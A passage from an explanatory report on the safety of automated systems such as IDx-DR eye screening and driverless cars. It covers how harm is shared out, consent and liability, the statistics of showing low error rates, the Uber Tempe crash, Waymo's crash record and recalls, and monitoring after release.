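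**Harm can move to new people.** The device would miss about 6 of the 50 patients with the disease who used to see an eye doctor. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the device's, they would have found about five of these six. Those five are worse off if they skip the examination because the device gave them a clear result. In other uses, the harm may fall on a recognizable group. Suppose automated cars cut a city's total pedestrian injuries by 40%, from 100 a year to 60, but injuries to wheelchair users quadruple, from 5 to 20.

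A defender of the new system can argue that keeping the old one also harms people, who have just as much claim to protection. If nobody can tell in advance who will benefit, everyone's risk falls, and everyone has a reason to accept the change. This argument works for patients who face similar risks, but not for the wheelchair users, who can see that their own risk has risen. Lower total harm is therefore not enough unless the supplier also checks the groups most likely to lose. The IDx-DR trial found no significant difference in sensitivity by race or sex, but if about 60 of its 198 cases were Black patients, a gap of up to about 10 percentage points could have gone undetected. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, Linnerooth-Bayer also considers whether risk is fairly distributed when asking if public caution is irrational.

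**The people exposed may not have agreed.** Pedestrians can't opt out of meeting an automated car the way patients can refuse an eye test. Even the application for IDx-DR, an eye test, contained no specific information on patients' views, according to the FDA's summary. The usual reply is that nobody agreed to the old risks either, and that requiring everyone's consent would block nearly every improvement. This argument is persuasive when a system reduces an existing risk, but weaker when it creates a new risk for people who gain nothing from it, such as innocent passers-by whose faces a camera scans. Public consultation can't replace individual consent, but it gives those people a chance to object before the system is in use.

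**Some mistakes can't be appealed or undone.** A specialist can correct a false alarm from IDx-DR at the next appointment, but nobody can restore sight lost after a missed case or time spent in jail. This is a reason to prefer systems that leave time for a second opinion before anyone acts. It isn't automatically a reason to prefer people over machines, because human mistakes can be just as permanent. An appeal procedure helps only people who know that something has gone wrong, and a patient whose disease was missed has no reason to complain. Suppliers therefore need to follow up a sample of patients whom the system cleared, as well as offer a way to appeal.

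**There may be no one to hold responsible.** When an automated system misreads a photograph, the supplier, clinic and operator can each blame the others, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake can face a complaint or a lawsuit. Contracts can solve part of this problem. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability in place of the clinicians, although *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. A clear promise to pay gives the manufacturer a reason to reduce errors and an injured patient someone to claim from. The company may not be able to afford the claims, however, so a clinic should also check its insurance.

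## How much testing shows that an error rate is low enough

A buyer or regulator who sets an error limit needs evidence that the system stays below it. The lower the limit, the more testing this takes. A few dozen images can be enough for a limit of 5%, but no feasible test could confirm the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets every image right in a test of n images. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because the test may have happened to include only images it could handle. If the true rate is p and the images are independent, the chance of a test without errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

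(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 100 images, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Solving the exact equation for n gives the size of test required:

| Limit on the error rate | Trials needed, all without error |
|---|---|
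| 10% | 29 images |
| 5% | 59 images |
| 1% | 299 images |
| 0.1% | 2,995 images |
| 1 failure per billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

These are minimum sizes, and even a good system will often fail such a test. One with a true error of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting all 59 images right, although it is well below the 5% limit. A larger test can allow some errors:

| Errors found | Images needed to show an error below 5% | Images needed to show an error below 1% |
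|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 |

If a test uses 336 images and allows up to 10 errors, a system with a 2% error rate passes about 92% of the time. A system closer to the 5% limit needs a much larger test. If its true error rate is 4%, it needs about 2,700 images to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%.

The buyer has to set the number of images and the number of permitted errors in advance. Adding images until the result looks good gives a bad system several chances to pass. Testing many systems also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If 20 suppliers each offer a system with a true error of 5%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets all 59 images right.

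The test images must also be independent of each other and come from the place where the system will be used. Fifty-nine frames from one video of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to 59.

A small test can show a low error rate while the upper limit on that rate is still high. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, simulated a simple classifier and estimated an upper limit from its scores. With 150 test cases, the classifier failed on 6.0% and the upper limit was 12.3%. With 300 cases, it failed on a similar 5.3%, but the limit fell to 7.9%.

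### Why wrong labels make a 1% limit impossible to confirm

Suppose 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A perfect system disagrees with each of those labels, so it has a 5% chance of passing the 299-image test. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the same system makes about 30 apparent errors on 1,000 images, and the upper limit on its error rate is about 4%. More images would not help, because the measured error rate would settle at 3%.

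To confirm that a system's error rate is below 1%, the buyer needs test labels with an error rate far below 1%, which usually means having several people check each image. About 12% of ImageNet-1k's labels are wrong, so the buyer can't use it to confirm a 1% limit unless someone corrects them first. Subtracting the share of wrong labels from the measured error rate isn't enough, because systems give some of the same wrong labels.

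### Software that must almost never fail

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long NASA would have to test software that is allowed to fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion. Such software would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Reaching the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

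Developers normally make software more reliable by fixing the faults they find, so some engineers hoped to predict the final failure rate from how much the rate fell with each fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

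They found one exception, a program that receives one input a day in use but can process 10 inputs a second in testing. It would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same target. An eye-screening device is somewhat similar, because it screens few patients a day and can process stored photographs quickly. However, the test would need about 400 million photographs, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each one.

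Safety engineers broadly accept these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but warns that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

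Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the second row, the test has an 80% chance of success. If the cars were only 5% safer, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes. It has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a fleet that drove for decades would be compared with outdated figures.

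In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini defends the conclusion for cases where miles without accidents are the only evidence. Engineers who want to release a car sooner therefore have to supply other kinds of evidence.

Computer simulation can produce millions of dangerous situations that a real car might meet once in several years. This helps developers find faults and check that a new version still handles old problems, but it is a poor way to estimate a failure rate because programmers have to think of each kind of situation and decide how often it occurs. Simulated scenes may also look different enough from real ones to change what the recognition software does.

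Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can gather useful evidence on injuries within a few million miles. Injury rates are a guide to death rates only if the system reduces both by a similar proportion. For example, a cautious car could avoid nearly every minor collision in town and still fail to recognize an overturned lorry at high speed.

**Arguments from design.** Engineers can write a safety case, which supports every safety claim with evidence. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 in 10,000 obstacles and fail independently, both miss only 1 in 100 million. Confirming each rate takes about 30,000 obstacles, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take 300 million. This argument depends on independence, which Butler and Finelli concluded experiments can't establish at such low failure rates, even for programs written by separate teams. The National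 Academies add that engineers cannot check before release whether their test objects represent the unfamiliar objects a system will encounter later.

**Staged release.** Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects, with rules that regulators revise at scheduled reviews as evidence comes in. A small fleet limits how many people bear the risk without having agreed to it, but collects evidence slowly. If the operator has to stop when the results are bad, staged release is still the most convincing of the four replies, because it measures the real system on real roads.

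### When a perception mistake becomes a system failure

All these calculations count failures of the whole vehicle, which are much rarer than mistakes by its recognition software. As with the airport signs, missing a pedestrian in one frame seldom matters if the software gets the next frame right. At 40 miles per hour and 10 frames a second, the car travels only 1.8 metres between frames, and a tracking program can carry the pedestrian's earlier position forward. If the software misses the same pedestrian for three seconds, the car travels 54 metres, which is more than it needs to stop.

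The best-known example of a lasting mistake is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had done in its 2019 accident report:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
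| 5.6 | a vehicle | kept its speed of about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | an unknown object | no reaction |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | a vehicle and an unknown object in turn | no reaction |
| 2.6 | a bicycle | no reaction |
| 1.5 | an unknown object | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | a bicycle in the car's path | held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | a bicycle in the car's path | sounded an alert and began to slow down |

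The sensors had picked her up about 110 metres away, far enough for the car to stop. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a marked crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the computer drove. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

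An error rate per image would not have revealed the danger, because fifty wrong frames count the same whether they show fifty pedestrians or one. The software could have avoided the crash without identifying the pedestrian correctly. Under a rule to slow down for unidentified objects, which the National Academies recommend, the changing classifications would have been a reason to brake.

### Waymo's crash record

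Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crash rate with that of average human drivers on ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

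| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences the company reports. Even allowing for the sampling error in a count of only three crashes, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

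An independent study found a similar result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. After excluding incidents that a person would not normally report to the police, the researchers found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was only 35% lower than for people in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

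Critics object to such comparisons partly because Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for injuries that human drivers don't report, using a national estimate that 32% of injuries go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

Waymo's cars are being compared with average drivers, who include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. Even if attentive, sober drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, they would have had about 29 over this distance, compared with Waymo's three. Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure, but that can't explain the drop in injured pedestrians and cyclists.

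Objections about where the cars drive are stronger. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars use urban roads the company has mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. The table counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not show a death rate. Even if nobody had died, 271 million miles would be slightly short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The miles were also driven with a series of software versions, and a good record for older versions is only indirect evidence about the current one.

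The figures are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the streets where the cars already operate, but much weaker evidence about freeways, new climates or the rarest disasters.

### Failures that crash statistics leave out

Waymo's recent trouble with regulators mostly concerns mistakes that injured nobody. In December 2025 it issued a recall, in practice a software update, because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026 into whether the update had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

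Construction zones caused a similar problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company issued a recall after cars drove past signs closing a ramp. More cars then entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

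Waymo stopped using freeways in every city, the second time that year it had stopped using them in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because of problems handling closed lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

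These incidents are consistent with the low crash rate. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle stopped school buses badly, because it rarely encounters them. The incidents also show how easily a company can overestimate a fix. Suppose the cars had driven past 1 in 200 stopped buses before the update. By the rule of three, the company would need about 600 encounters without a mistake to show that the rate had fallen below that level, so a few successful demonstrations would be very weak evidence that the update worked.

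### Monitoring after release

Testing before release can't establish how often the rarest failures happen, so the operator has to keep measuring afterwards. At a minimum, the operator needs to count all the cases the system handled, because the number of errors alone doesn't give an error rate. IIHS found that US rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles, so it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute considers the present reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

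An image recognition service should also record the software version, camera and place for each case, the system's confidence, and whether it declined to answer. It should record near misses and occasions when a person overruled the system. Staff should check a random sample of the system's answers as well as any complaints. The National Academies recommend a permanent routine of detecting objects the system has never seen before, collecting examples of them and retraining the system.

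Before releasing a system, operators should decide what results would make them withdraw it, because they have less reason then to explain bad results away. Suppose a company has accepted a 5% error rate and checks 400 randomly chosen answers a month. It expects 20 errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 30 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every four or five years. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the company has about a 96% chance of noticing in the first month. An increase to 6% would trigger an investigation in only about one month in eight, so the company should also look at totals over a longer period.

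A monthly count is too slow a way to catch severe mistakes. One wrongful arrest, or one car that drives past a school bus while children are crossing, is reason enough to stop the affected use until someone understands the cause. California acted on a few incidents, none of which would have appeared in the injury figures.

Withdrawal can be partial. California's order covered freeways but let Waymo keep carrying passengers on other roads, where the evidence in its favour was much better. The order stays in force until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. An operator can withdraw a system quickly only if it has kept another way to do the work, such as staff who still know how to read the images.
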